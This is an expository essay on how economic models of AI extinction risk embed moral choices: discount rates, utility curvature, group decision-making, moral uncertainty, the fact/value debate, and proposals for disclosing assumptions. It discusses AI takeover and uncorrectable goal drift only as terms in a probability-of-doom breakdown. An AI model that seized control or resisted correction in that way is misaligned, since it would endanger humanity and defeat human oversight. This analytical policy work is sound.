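Some of the panel's disagreement is clearly factual. Darrell Duffie thinks that suppliers who finance their own customers make the system more fragile, while Jonathan Parker thinks this keeps the risk away from banks and pension funds. Steve Kaplan agrees that there is probably a risk to the economy, but adds that the balance of risk and return is "extremely favorable", which is a judgment about whether the risk is worth taking. The poll records only that he agrees. To separate factual disagreement about extinction from disagreement about values, pollsters would have to ask each expert how likely extinction is and the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI.

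### Groups that change their minds

A group that accepts some compromise between its members' discount rates may still be unable to keep to its own plans. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) illustrates this with a couple. Constantine counts wellbeing tomorrow half as much as wellbeing today, and Patience counts it 80 percent as much. They choose whatever gives the largest sum of their discounted wellbeing.

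| Choice | Take 10 units each at the earlier date | Wait a day for 15 units each | They choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10 + 10 = 20 | 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 | the earlier date |
| Tomorrow or the day after | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35 | to wait |

Today they plan to wait when tomorrow comes, but they will then face the choice in the top row and take the 10 units. Neither would ever change their mind this way if deciding alone. A government that averaged its citizens' discount rates could similarly promise to hold back next year's AI for more safety tests, then release it when the time came, without having learned anything new.

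Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem is general. Suppose people with different discount rates share the same stream of consumption, and a group evaluates it by the same rule at every date. If the rule always respects unanimous preferences and never leads to a change of plan, it must follow one member's preferences alone. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, proves that social preferences that respect unanimity, ignore the past and stay consistent can treat all dates alike only if everybody has the same constant discount rate. When Jackson and Yariv had people in a laboratory choose for others who differed in patience, three quarters favoured the present in this way, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent.

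Majority voting doesn't solve the problem. Although a vote on a single discount rate has the median as its winner, a vote on actual plans may have no winner at all. Take three voters who count wellbeing next year 20, 50 and 90 percent as much as wellbeing now:

| Plan | Value to the 20% voter | Value to the 50% voter | Value to the 90% voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 45 now and 100 in two years | 49 | 70 | 126 |
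| B: 25 now and 110 next year | 47 | 80 | 124 |
| C: 150 next year | 30 | 75 | 135 |

Plan A beats plan B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. Jackson and Yariv show that such cycles are hard to avoid under any voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator, unless the range of plans is very limited.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that a group can keep to its plans without a dictator if the weights on its members change over time. Each member's weight has to shrink at that member's own discount rate. Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, but after one day their weights must be 5 to 8, and after ten days Patience must count 110 times as much as Constantine. Millner and Heal show that this is equivalent to giving both people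 constant weights and measuring their wellbeing over their whole lives, discounted back to the day they made the plan. The change in weights looks unfair if we consider only how much each person still has to gain.

That reply works better for a couple than for a civilisation. With ρ at 1 and 5 percent, the patient view would have to count 55 times as much as the impatient one after a century. The people alive then would be bound by weights they had never agreed to. Millner and Heal themselves think fixed weights describe decisions that pass from one generation to the next more realistically, although fixed weights bring back the changes of plan.

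### Averaging planners

The same difficulty arises with the curvature parameter, γ. In Jones's one-time gamble, where AI raises growth to 10 percent, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 35 percent at a γ of about 1 and 1.9 percent at a γ of 3. A modeller who gives these two values equal weight could set γ to their average, 2, and get a threshold of 4.9 percent, or average the two thresholds and get about 18 percent.

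Philosophers study a version of this problem called moral uncertainty, or being unsure which moral view is correct. The best-known proposal is to maximise expected moral value. The planner multiplies how good an option is on each view by their confidence in that view, then adds the results, as they would with uncertainty about the weather. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this proposal in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*.

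The sum is meaningful only if the views share a common unit. Multiplying all the utilities of one of Jones's planners by 1,000 would not change that planner's advice, but it would let that planner dominate the average. The results below come from adding up the two planners' welfare, with equal confidence in each, under three ways of matching their units. Extinction is worth zero in every case.

| What has the same value for both planners | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
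|---|---|
| an extra dollar today | 23% |
| the whole future with a successful AI | 18% |
| the improvement that a successful AI brings | 3.6% |

Making the value of a dollar today equal across planners is perhaps the most natural choice of unit, since they already agree about small changes to today's consumption, but no observation could show that it is right. Making the value of the whole future equal instead gives the average of their thresholds, so someone who averages thresholds has chosen that unit without noticing.

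Gamma discounting also makes a hidden choice of this kind, by assuming that a dollar today has the same value on every view. If a dollar in 100 years has the same value on every view instead, a dollar today is worth 148 times that amount on the impatient view and only 2.7 times on the patient one. The impatient view then dominates the average, and the effective rate over the century is 4.3 percent rather than 1.7. Economists call this conflict the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. They have proposed solutions for uncertain interest rates, where markets provide a way to compare dollars at different dates, but moral theories are not traded in any market.

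### When the stakes decide

The total and person-affecting views seem easier to compare, because they agree about how good a life is for the person living it. In the earlier example with ten people, the long future is 30 units better on the total view and 10 units worse on the person-affecting view. If a unit of wellbeing counts the same on both views, the long future has the higher expected value whenever the planner's confidence in the total view is above 25 percent.

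If the long future contains 1,000 later people instead of ten, the planner needs only 0.25 percent confidence in the total view to choose that future. With a million later people, a confidence of one in 400,000 is enough. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argued in 2017 that, quite generally, the total view and similar theories come to determine what a planner should do as the possible population grows, even if the planner finds them very implausible. The planner in effect follows whichever theory has the largest stakes, much as the most patient economist determines the discount rate for the distant future.

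Some people accept this conclusion, arguing that it would be reckless to ignore a million possible lives just because we think the total view is probably wrong. Others suspect the reasoning is flawed, since it would let any theory with large enough stakes determine the choice. A planner could prevent this by rescaling both views so that the choice matters equally on each. The planner would then favor the long future only if the total view is more likely than not. This keeps a theory the planner barely believes from determining the choice, but it also makes a future with a trillion people no more important than one with ten.

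### The moral parliament

Bostrom proposed the moral parliament in 2009 and later invoked it to defend his paper on the timing of superintelligence. The planner imagines a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to the planner's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Because the delegates have votes instead of units of value, a view can't win merely because its stakes are enormous. Its delegates can still do well on the issue they care about most by giving way on others.

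Under simple majority rule, a view with 51 percent of the seats would win every time. To give the majority a reason to compromise, Bostrom suggested that the delegates should bargain as if a vote were a lottery, in which an option with 10 percent of the votes has a 10 percent chance of winning.

Suppose the person-affecting view has 90 percent of the seats and the total view has 10 percent. In Bostrom's example, where a 50 percent extinction risk falls by a tenth each year, people alive today do best with a launch after 9.4 years. Suppose the total view's delegates would rather wait 40 years.

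| Outcome | Extinction risk | Expected years of life for people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
| Launch after 40 years | 0.7% | 537 |
| Lottery with 90% and 10% chances | 17% | 872 |
| Compromise: launch after 15 years | 10% | 876 |

Both groups prefer the compromise to the lottery. Under the compromise, people alive today lose about 4 percent of their expected years compared with the launch date they prefer, and the extinction risk nearly halves. A planner who followed the likelier view would launch after 9.4 years, and one who maximised expected moral value, measuring both views in a common unit, would wait much longer if the future could be large enough.

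Someone still has to write the parliament's rules. The delegates for the total view would have much less bargaining power if a failure to agree led to an immediate launch instead of a lottery, and much more if it led to a ban on AI. The compromise would also last only if the parliament had given up its power to reverse it, because after 9.4 years people alive at the time would gain by launching at once, and their delegates would have 90 percent of the votes.

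## Can welfare economics separate facts from values?

A moral parliament can bargain over ρ or γ only after someone has separated the moral questions from the factual ones. Economists have disagreed since the 1930s about whether that is possible in welfare economics, the study of whether one state of society is better than another.

### The case for keeping them apart

In 1920 Arthur Pigou argued for redistribution on the grounds that an extra $1,000 matters far more to a destitute person than to a rich one, so moving the money raises total utility. Lionel Robbins objected in a 1932 book that this reasoning added an ethical premise to economics, as Mongin (2008) explains in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*. We may be able to observe that a man cares less about $1,000 after becoming rich, but no observation shows that he cares less about it than a poor man does.

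Robbins concluded that economics deals with "ascertainable facts" and ethics with "valuations and obligations", and that a "logical gulf" separates them. He relied partly on David Hume's point that statements about what is the case never by themselves imply what ought to be. He also thought the separation was useful. If people disagree about ends, he wrote, "it is a case of thy blood or mine", but if they disagree about means, they can look at the evidence together.

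The objection about comparing people mostly doesn't apply to Jones's simple model, because everyone in it is identical. In expectation, they all gain or all lose from the AI, so the planner doesn't have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The planner can't avoid that comparison in a model where people differ.

After Robbins, many economists tried to avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's by using Pareto's criterion, under which a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Hilary Putnam's *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004) objects that this is a very weak test, since even the defeat of Nazi Germany fails it because Hitler ended up worse off. The criterion is also not much help with AI. In Jones's one-time gamble with 10 percent growth, someone with a γ of about 1 accepts an extinction risk of up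 to 35 percent, while someone with a γ of 2 accepts up to 4.9 percent. At any risk in between, one of them wants the AI and the other doesn't, so neither choice satisfies the criterion. The criterion isn't neutral either. Abram Bergson, who helped develop the new welfare economics, called it a "value proposition" in 1938.

Bergson and Paul Samuelson had a better way to keep facts and values apart. Somebody supplies a social welfare function that expresses an ethical view, and the economist works out which policies rank highest under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* quotes Samuelson's 1947 remark that economists can legitimately examine the consequences of value judgments "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Abram Bergson*, Bergson's function also allowed for ethical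 creeds based on duties.

As Mongin says, Hume's point shows that a moral conclusion needs a moral premise, but economists remain free to include one. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Charles Pigden, no conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that never mention hedgehogs, but that gives zoologists no reason to leave hedgehogs out of their premises.

The modern version of the idea is a conditional statement. If γ is 2, extinction scores zero and the forecasts are right, then Jones's planner accepts a 4 percent risk. People with opposite moral views can agree that the algebra is correct. Robbins accepted a similar approach. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, he still considered the assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction more ethical than scientific, but he did not object to economists exploring its implications.

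### Words that describe and judge

Putnam denies that we can always divide a word's meaning into a neutral description and a separate judgment. To tell courage from rashness, for example, we need a view about which risks are worth taking. He finds description and judgment similarly entangled in terms economists use to describe how people live, such as "well nourished" and "premature mortality".

"Welfare" is the most important such word in the AI models, which measure it mainly by consumption. Putnam draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who found that men in China and in the Indian state of Kerala were more likely to reach old age than African American men, who were much richer. Jones's formula would reflect part of this difference, because it counts years of life as well as consumption. It would leave out other things that Sen thinks matter, such as self-respect and the ability to take part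 in community life. Asking people whether they are satisfied doesn't solve the problem, because someone who has been deprived for a long time may have learned to want very little.

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical hypothesis about causes or correlations "mixed" if at least one of its variables is defined using a value judgment. To test the hypothesis that long commutes reduce well-being, for example, researchers first have to decide whether well-being means feeling good, being satisfied with life or functioning well.

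The choice of welfare measure can reverse the result. Alexandrova cites a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their day-to-day emotions. If we measure welfare by life evaluation, and it rises with the logarithm of consumption, Jones's planner accepts a 33 percent risk of extinction. If we measure it by emotions, and they no longer improve as consumption rises above today's level, the planner accepts no risk for more wealth. In 2023 Kahneman and a former critic, Matthew Killingsworth, reanalysed the evidence together and found that most people's emotional well-being does keep rising with income. But this finding doesn't settle whether a planner should maximise emotional well-being.

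γ sounds less like a moral term than "welfare" does, because economists can infer it from how people behave. But a planner who uses it to compare what a dollar is worth to a rich person and to a poor one takes the step from one person to another that Robbins refused to call science.

Even the description involves some judgment. The wording of a question affects people's choices, so an economist who wants a single γ has to decide which answers express what people really want. Alexandrova notes that some economists speak of "clean" preferences. Mongin goes further and argues that economists make a value judgment whenever they use a principle of rationality to fill in a person's preferences. One such principle is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Mongin's claim seems too strong if an economist adopts the principle only because it predicts behaviour well, but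 it is more convincing when a planner uses the principle to make decisions for people who don't follow it.

### How much evidence is enough?

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that values can also affect which factual claims a scientist accepts. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the remaining chance of error is small enough. How small it needs to be depends on how bad an error would be. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. We should demand stronger evidence for the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than for the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had required themselves to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

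The shape of the utility curve at levels of wealth nobody has experienced is a good example. Suppose the evidence from ordinary incomes fits log utility and γ = 2 equally well, and a planner has to choose between the two plans they recommend. The table shows expected welfare in Jones's simple model, where welfare today is 6.

| True curve | Run the AI for 4.5 years | Run the AI for 40 years |
|---|---|---|
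| Log utility (γ = 1) | 6.17 | 6.70 |
| γ = 2 | 6.08 | 4.68 |

Wrongly accepting log utility causes a loss of 1.40, while wrongly accepting γ = 2 causes a loss of 0.54. The planner should therefore choose the longer run only if log utility is at least 72 percent likely to be right. If extinction also involves a loss of 1 on this scale beyond the deaths themselves, the required probability rises to 87 percent, even though the evidence about the curve is the same.

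Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument, also applies it to smaller decisions within a study. For instance, an economist who estimates γ has to decide whether the evidence of publication bias is strong enough to justify correcting for it. If Elminejad and colleagues' sevenfold correction is wrong, a planner who relies on it will take too much risk with everyone's lives.

One reply is that scientists don't need to accept any hypothesis. According to *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought they should report how uncertain they are and let decision makers apply their own values. An economist could give each curve a probability and let the planner choose a plan. Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that anyone who reports a probability of 72 percent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 72 percent. This is true, but accepting the probability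 may matter much less than accepting the original hypothesis. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little further uncertainty.

That condition probably holds for the utility curve close to today's incomes. At much higher incomes, where there are no data, the probabilities depend heavily on which curves the economist thought of including. Climate scientists can at least test their models against past weather. Even so, Eric Winsberg argues that social values unavoidably influence the probabilities their models produce, though Wendy Parker replies in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* that he exaggerates how much. Research on AI catastrophe has less evidence to draw on. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 papers on the subject in *AI going rogue?* and complained of "bold yet often unsubstantiated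 claims", including some about growth.

### "Given these values"

Alexandrova objects to the conditional defence. The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished between endorsing an ideal and judging how far something meets it. Researchers could apply that distinction by rewriting each mixed claim in the form "if well-being means this, then that follows". Alexandrova thinks this only moves the value judgment elsewhere, because there are too many definitions to study them all and somebody has to choose among them. Further value judgments come up at every stage of the research. She also thinks rewriting claims this way would waste what scientists have learned about values from studying the facts. Psychologists who know what happens to children in orphanages, for example, have good reasons for counting attachment as part of a child's well-being.

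*Values in science* (Peters, 2020) defends the conditional form. A researcher might choose a definition because nobody has studied it yet, or report how many people in a community accept it. Philosophers and elected officials who decide on values can still consult the scientists, and would do their job badly if they didn't. An explicit condition also makes it harder for economists to pass off their own idea of well-being as the correct one. But Peters concedes that scientists often leave such conditions unstated.

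Peters seems to be right about γ. If a paper reports results at 1, 2 and 3, readers can find the value closest to their own view and ignore the others. The economist chooses which values to print, but a reader who prefers 1.5 can put it into the formula. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends this way of writing on democratic grounds, arguing that public decisions should rest on shared standards, so scientists should qualify claims that depend on standards many people reject.

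The defence is weaker when the value judgment lies in the structure of the model, because the reader has no parameter to change. One example is representing everyone by a single average person. Suppose that all the gains from AI go to half the population, while the other half stays at today's consumption. If average consumption still grows by 10 percent a year, the optimum in the simple model with log utility is still 40 years of AI, with a 33 percent risk of extinction. A planner who added up log utility person by person would stop after about seven years, at a risk of 7 percent. How AI's gains will be divided is a factual question, but a planner who looks only at the average treats a dollar as equally valuable whoever receives it, and many people would reject that.

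The same problem arises when a model counts consumption as the only good besides survival. A reader who values self-government cannot give it any weight. The assumption that welfare is additive is even harder to notice. A model that adds up everyone's wellbeing leaves out ε, Bommier and Zuber's parameter for catastrophe aversion, and omitting it has the same effect as setting it to zero.

The conditional statement remains true in all these cases. If only average consumption matters, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. But someone who rejects that assumption learns nothing about what their own values imply, and may not realise that the result depends on an assumption. Alexandrova reports that a UK Treasury economist once told a civil servant that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" An economist who believes that is unlikely to state the method as an assumption.

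A modeller can fix a particular omission by adding a parameter. For example, Growiec and Prettner's μ lets a planner care about inequality separately from risk. But no model can include every moral view and still yield recommendations. Bergson's function was general enough to allow almost any ethics, so it yields no recommendations until someone specifies which ethical values to use.

### A useful distinction without a sharp line

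Even so, some numbers in a model are more subjective than others. Evidence can correct a growth forecast and, to some extent, an estimate of γ, but not a choice of ρ. Careful mathematics is also possible when facts and values are entangled. *Entanglement throughout Economic Science* credits Partha Dasgupta with a social welfare function that is both rigorous and openly ethical.

Putnam rejects only a strict dichotomy between facts and values, in which every statement is one or the other and values cannot be reasoned about. He accepts an ordinary distinction between them, even though people can draw it in several ways. Critics of the AI models need that distinction too, because accusing economists of presenting moral choices as measurements makes sense only if people can tell the two apart. *Inductive risk*, an article in the journal *Theoria*, treats freedom from values as an ideal that scientists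 should follow "as much as possible", even if they never fully achieve it.

Alexandrova recommends checking whether a disputed value changes the answer before arguing about which value is right. People who disagree about whether γ is 1, 2 or 3, for example, can still agree to leave Jones's AI switched off if its yearly extinction risk is 2 percent. Where the answer does change, she recommends consulting the people affected. Between 2010 and 2012 the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public how it should measure national well-being. It settled on a mixture that included happiness, life satisfaction, life expectancy and education.

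Such consultations can do more than record preferences, because people give reasons for their values and sometimes change their minds. Andrew Leigh's comparison between Columbus and everyone alive today, for example, might persuade someone to give up a 5 percent rate of pure time preference. A choice of ρ can therefore be criticized even though it is a value judgment. Robbins's "thy blood or mine" suggests instead that people could only report their preferences, which would make consulting them seem pointless. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that this kind of positivism did welfare economics great harm and encouraged many economists to see theoretical work on social welfare as an "unpromising dead end". Putnam worries that people say "that's a value judgment" to end a discussion, and critics of economic models can make that mistake as easily as economists.

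## Are the value judgements really hidden, and how could they be shown?

The comparison below shows how five papers treat their moral choices, so readers can judge whether economists hide them. Four of the papers have already been discussed. The fifth, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), models dangerous technology in general rather than AI alone.

In their model, better technology makes people richer but also puts them in more danger, and the planner can give up some consumption for safety. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, then consumption is A·x and the yearly risk of catastrophe is

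δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant, α sets how fast technology raises the risk, and β sets how strongly restraint lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption to lower the risk. If the curvature γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, but if γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain eventually. With the paper's example values, the risk eventually halves about every 170 years at γ = 1.5 and every 70 years at γ = 3.

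In Jones's models, γ determines how much risk the planner should accept. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, it also determines how much danger people will face. In their example, humanity has a 65 percent chance of survival from today. That figure looks like a forecast, but it depends on how much the planner cares about consumption.

### Five papers compared

In the table, "varied" means that the paper reports results for more than one value, and "justified" means that it gives a reason for its choice. "Stated" means that it reports the choice without varying or justifying it, and "absent" means that it doesn't mention the choice.

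| Paper | Curvature | Time preference | Whose lives count | Animals and digital minds | A world after humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones (2024) | varied, justified | varied | stated (present and future people) | absent | absent |
| Jones (2025) | stated | stated | varied, justified | absent | absent |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | varied, justified | varied, justified | stated (two readings allowed) | absent | absent |
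| Growiec and Prettner | varied, justified | varied | stated (three views described, none chosen) | stated (excluded) | stated (worth zero) |
| Bostrom | varied, justified | varied | justified (people alive today) | justified (digital minds set aside) | absent |

The row for Trammell and Aschenbrenner describes the 2024 version of their paper. They have revised it since, and Gan cites a version from January 2026.

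The critics complain most about curvature and time preference, but the first two columns show that these authors treat those two choices more openly than anything else. The exception is Jones, who fixes both in a 2025 paper on safety spending and calls such parameters "conventional". But varying them would have made little difference. Solving the same equation at γ = 1 and γ = 3 gives optimal spending of 18 and 14 percent of GDP, compared with 15.8 percent at Jones's γ of 2, and removing the explicit discounting gives 17 percent. The weight on future people is the moral choice that matters most in that model, and Jones does vary it.

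The critics have a better case in the last two columns. None of the five papers reports how its results would change if animals, digital minds or AI successors counted, though Bostrom, like Growiec and Prettner, at least acknowledges leaving some of them out.

Some of the justifications are also weaker than they look. Growiec and Prettner, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, cite Chetty's work on working hours to support a γ above 1. Chetty's evidence is consistent with the 1.5 they use, but his average estimate is below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say openly that they also concentrate on values above 1 because this case "generates the important results".

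They take their discount rate of 2 percent from "central estimates from the macroeconomics literature". They define this rate as pure time preference plus any natural, unavoidable risk of extinction, and they cite an estimate that the natural risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Almost all of the 2 percent must therefore be pure time preference, which gives a life a century from now about 14 percent of the weight of a life today. A good fit to saving and interest rates doesn't justify giving lives so much less weight because they come later.

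Where a choice appears in a paper also matters, because many people read only the abstract. The abstracts of Bostrom's paper and Jones's 2025 paper both say whose lives count. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's abstract doesn't mention that survival in their main model requires γ above 1, although their introduction says that utility must be "concave enough". Growiec and Prettner's abstract says that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial spending on safety, but doesn't mention γ. That omission does little harm, because they reach the same conclusion at low values of γ.

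### Is the Ramsey framework the problem?

In Forbes' *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, James Broughel of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute makes a broader objection to a 2023 paper by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on regulating transformative technologies. Jones summarises the paper as showing that delaying adoption can be best if some of the costs are irreversible.

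A simple example shows how moral inputs enter an argument of this kind. Suppose a technology would bring a benefit of 1 every year, but has a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent yearly loss instead. Waiting a year would reveal which outcome to expect. If the harm were reversible, the planner could adopt the technology at once and stop at the first sign of trouble. If it is permanent, waiting is better when the yearly loss would exceed 0.09 at a time preference of 1 percent, or 0.44 at 5 percent. The loss must therefore be much larger to justify the same delay to a more impatient planner. The size assigned to the loss is also partly a moral question if the harm includes deaths.

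Broughel objects that Acemoglu and Lensman rely on the Ramsey growth framework, in which a planner maximises discounted utility over time. Economists use the same framework to estimate the damage from carbon emissions, and Broughel thinks it rests on "shaky scientific ground". He fears that AI economics, like climate economics before it, will lend academic authority to a policy agenda chosen in advance, in this case the agenda of people who predict an AI apocalypse.

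He is right about the common ancestry, which Growiec and Prettner acknowledge by citing Ramsey for their welfare function. But the framework doesn't reliably favour the people he is worried about. Jones's log-utility planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose planner also maximises discounted utility, conclude that concern for humanity's survival should typically lead us to speed technology up. In a revised version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they say that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth "may easily be high". Economists who wanted a particular answer from a Ramsey model would have to get it through the parameter values or what they left out. Dropping the framework wouldn't remove those choices, because anyone who compares costs today with benefits in 2100 gives later people some weight, whether or not they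 write it as a parameter.

Some supporters of regulation share this kind of suspicion too. Kysar, for example, favours stronger environmental protection and made a similar complaint about the value of a statistical life.

### Ways of showing the choices

The article in the Cato Institute's magazine that accused researchers of presenting discount rates as science calls for the moral side of climate policy to be "transparent", rather than for a different framework. It quotes the US National Academies' view that ρ and γ "are never observable, but require an ethical judgment". It also describes how the official US estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide fell from $42 under President Obama to $7 or less in President Trump's first term, then rose to $190 under President Biden. Much of the change came from the discount rate. The article also criticises the second Trump administration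 for dismissing the estimates altogether.

A modeller could start by listing factual and moral inputs separately. On the factual side, Growiec and Prettner already break the probability of doom into four parts: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that its goals are right at first but go wrong later and can't be corrected (p₄).

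p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each part is 50 percent, the total is 19 percent. A reader who finds that too high can see which part to dispute. Growiec and Prettner don't break ρ into parts in this way.

The table below applies the idea to Jones's one-time gamble. In the baseline, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. Each row changes only one input.

| Input | Kind | Baseline | Alternative | Highest acceptable risk with the alternative |
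|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with AI | factual | 10% | 5% | 3.2% |
| Growth without AI | factual | 2% | 1% | 7.3% |
| Death rate after success | factual | 1% | 0.5% | 29% |
| Value of a year of life today | mixed | 6 years of consumption | 12 years | 2.6% |
| Curvature | mixed | 2 | 1.5 | 10% |
| Pure time preference | moral | 2% | 0.1%, as in the Stern review | 0.5% |
| Whose lives count | moral | present and future people | only people alive today | 5.5% |
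| Badness of extinction | moral | the loss of human wellbeing | ten times that | 0.5% |
| World after humanity | moral and factual | worth nothing | half as good as a human future with AI | 9.8% |
| Animals | moral and factual | don't count | add half as much as human welfare without AI, and die out with us | 3.3% |

The last column gives a threshold for each view instead of a recommendation, so readers can supply their own estimate of the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3 percent would go ahead on every row, and someone who puts it at 40 percent would refuse on every row, so neither has to settle any of the moral questions in the table. Most people whose estimates fall in between have to settle some of them, and they can see which ones. At a risk of 8 percent, for example, the decision depends on whether a world run by AI would be worth anything, but not on whether future people count.

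The climate economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch want experts to compare whole policies instead of parameters. They think expert assessments should work like maps, showing several possible paths along with each path's underlying values and likely consequences. The public and its representatives would then choose among them. For AI, the paths might include building it now, pausing for ten years, or spending heavily on safety first. People could also revise their aims after seeing where those aims lead. For example, someone might favour a very low ρ until they saw how much it would require people today to give up.

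Economists could also get the values from citizens. Few people have an opinion about ρ, but most could say how many lives saved a century from now would be as good as one saved today. An answer of 1.1 implies a ρ of 0.1 percent, while 2.7 implies 1 percent and 20 implies 3 percent. Answers to the leaky-bucket question imply a value of γ in the same way. But first answers are unstable. Coleman and colleagues found that one extra question halved people's threshold for making extinction a top priority.

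A citizens' panel that met over several weekends, questioned experts and argued about the answers might reach more settled views. But it would be small, and whoever wrote its briefing papers would have a lot of influence. Like a national election, it would also leave out foreigners and people not yet born.

### What disclosure costs

The disclosure table has ten inputs with two values each, giving 1,024 possible combinations. No minister could use that many results, but changing one input at a time can mislead. In the table, counting only people alive today raises the threshold only from 4.9 to 5.5 percent. With Stern's time preference of 0.1 percent, the same change raises it from 0.5 to 3.7 percent. A reader who saw only the table would wrongly conclude that including future people hardly affects the threshold. A modeller could instead report results for a few complete moral views, each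 with its own ρ, γ and population view, but would then have to decide which views to include.

Authors can also choose alternatives that make a result look more robust than it is. Printing a γ of 1.5 next to the baseline of 2 suggests that the acceptable risk might double, but 1.01 would have shown it rising sevenfold, to 35 percent. Citing data doesn't prevent this. The Cato Institute's article points out that Nordhaus's recent preferred rate of 4.5 percent and the Biden administration's 2 percent both came from the same US Treasury yields. It would help if someone other than the author chose the alternatives before anyone had seen the results.

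A disclosure table also can't include an input the model doesn't have. Earlier sections gave moral examples, such as self-government and consent, but the missing input can be factual too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner complain that much of this literature treats standing still as perfectly safe. Jones's gamble does this, because AI is the only threat to humanity in it. If other dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, and a successful AI would remove them, the highest acceptable risk from AI rises from 4.9 to 9.6 percent with every moral input unchanged. That is a bigger change than most rows in the table produce, and a reader would probably learn of it only from someone who had built a different model.
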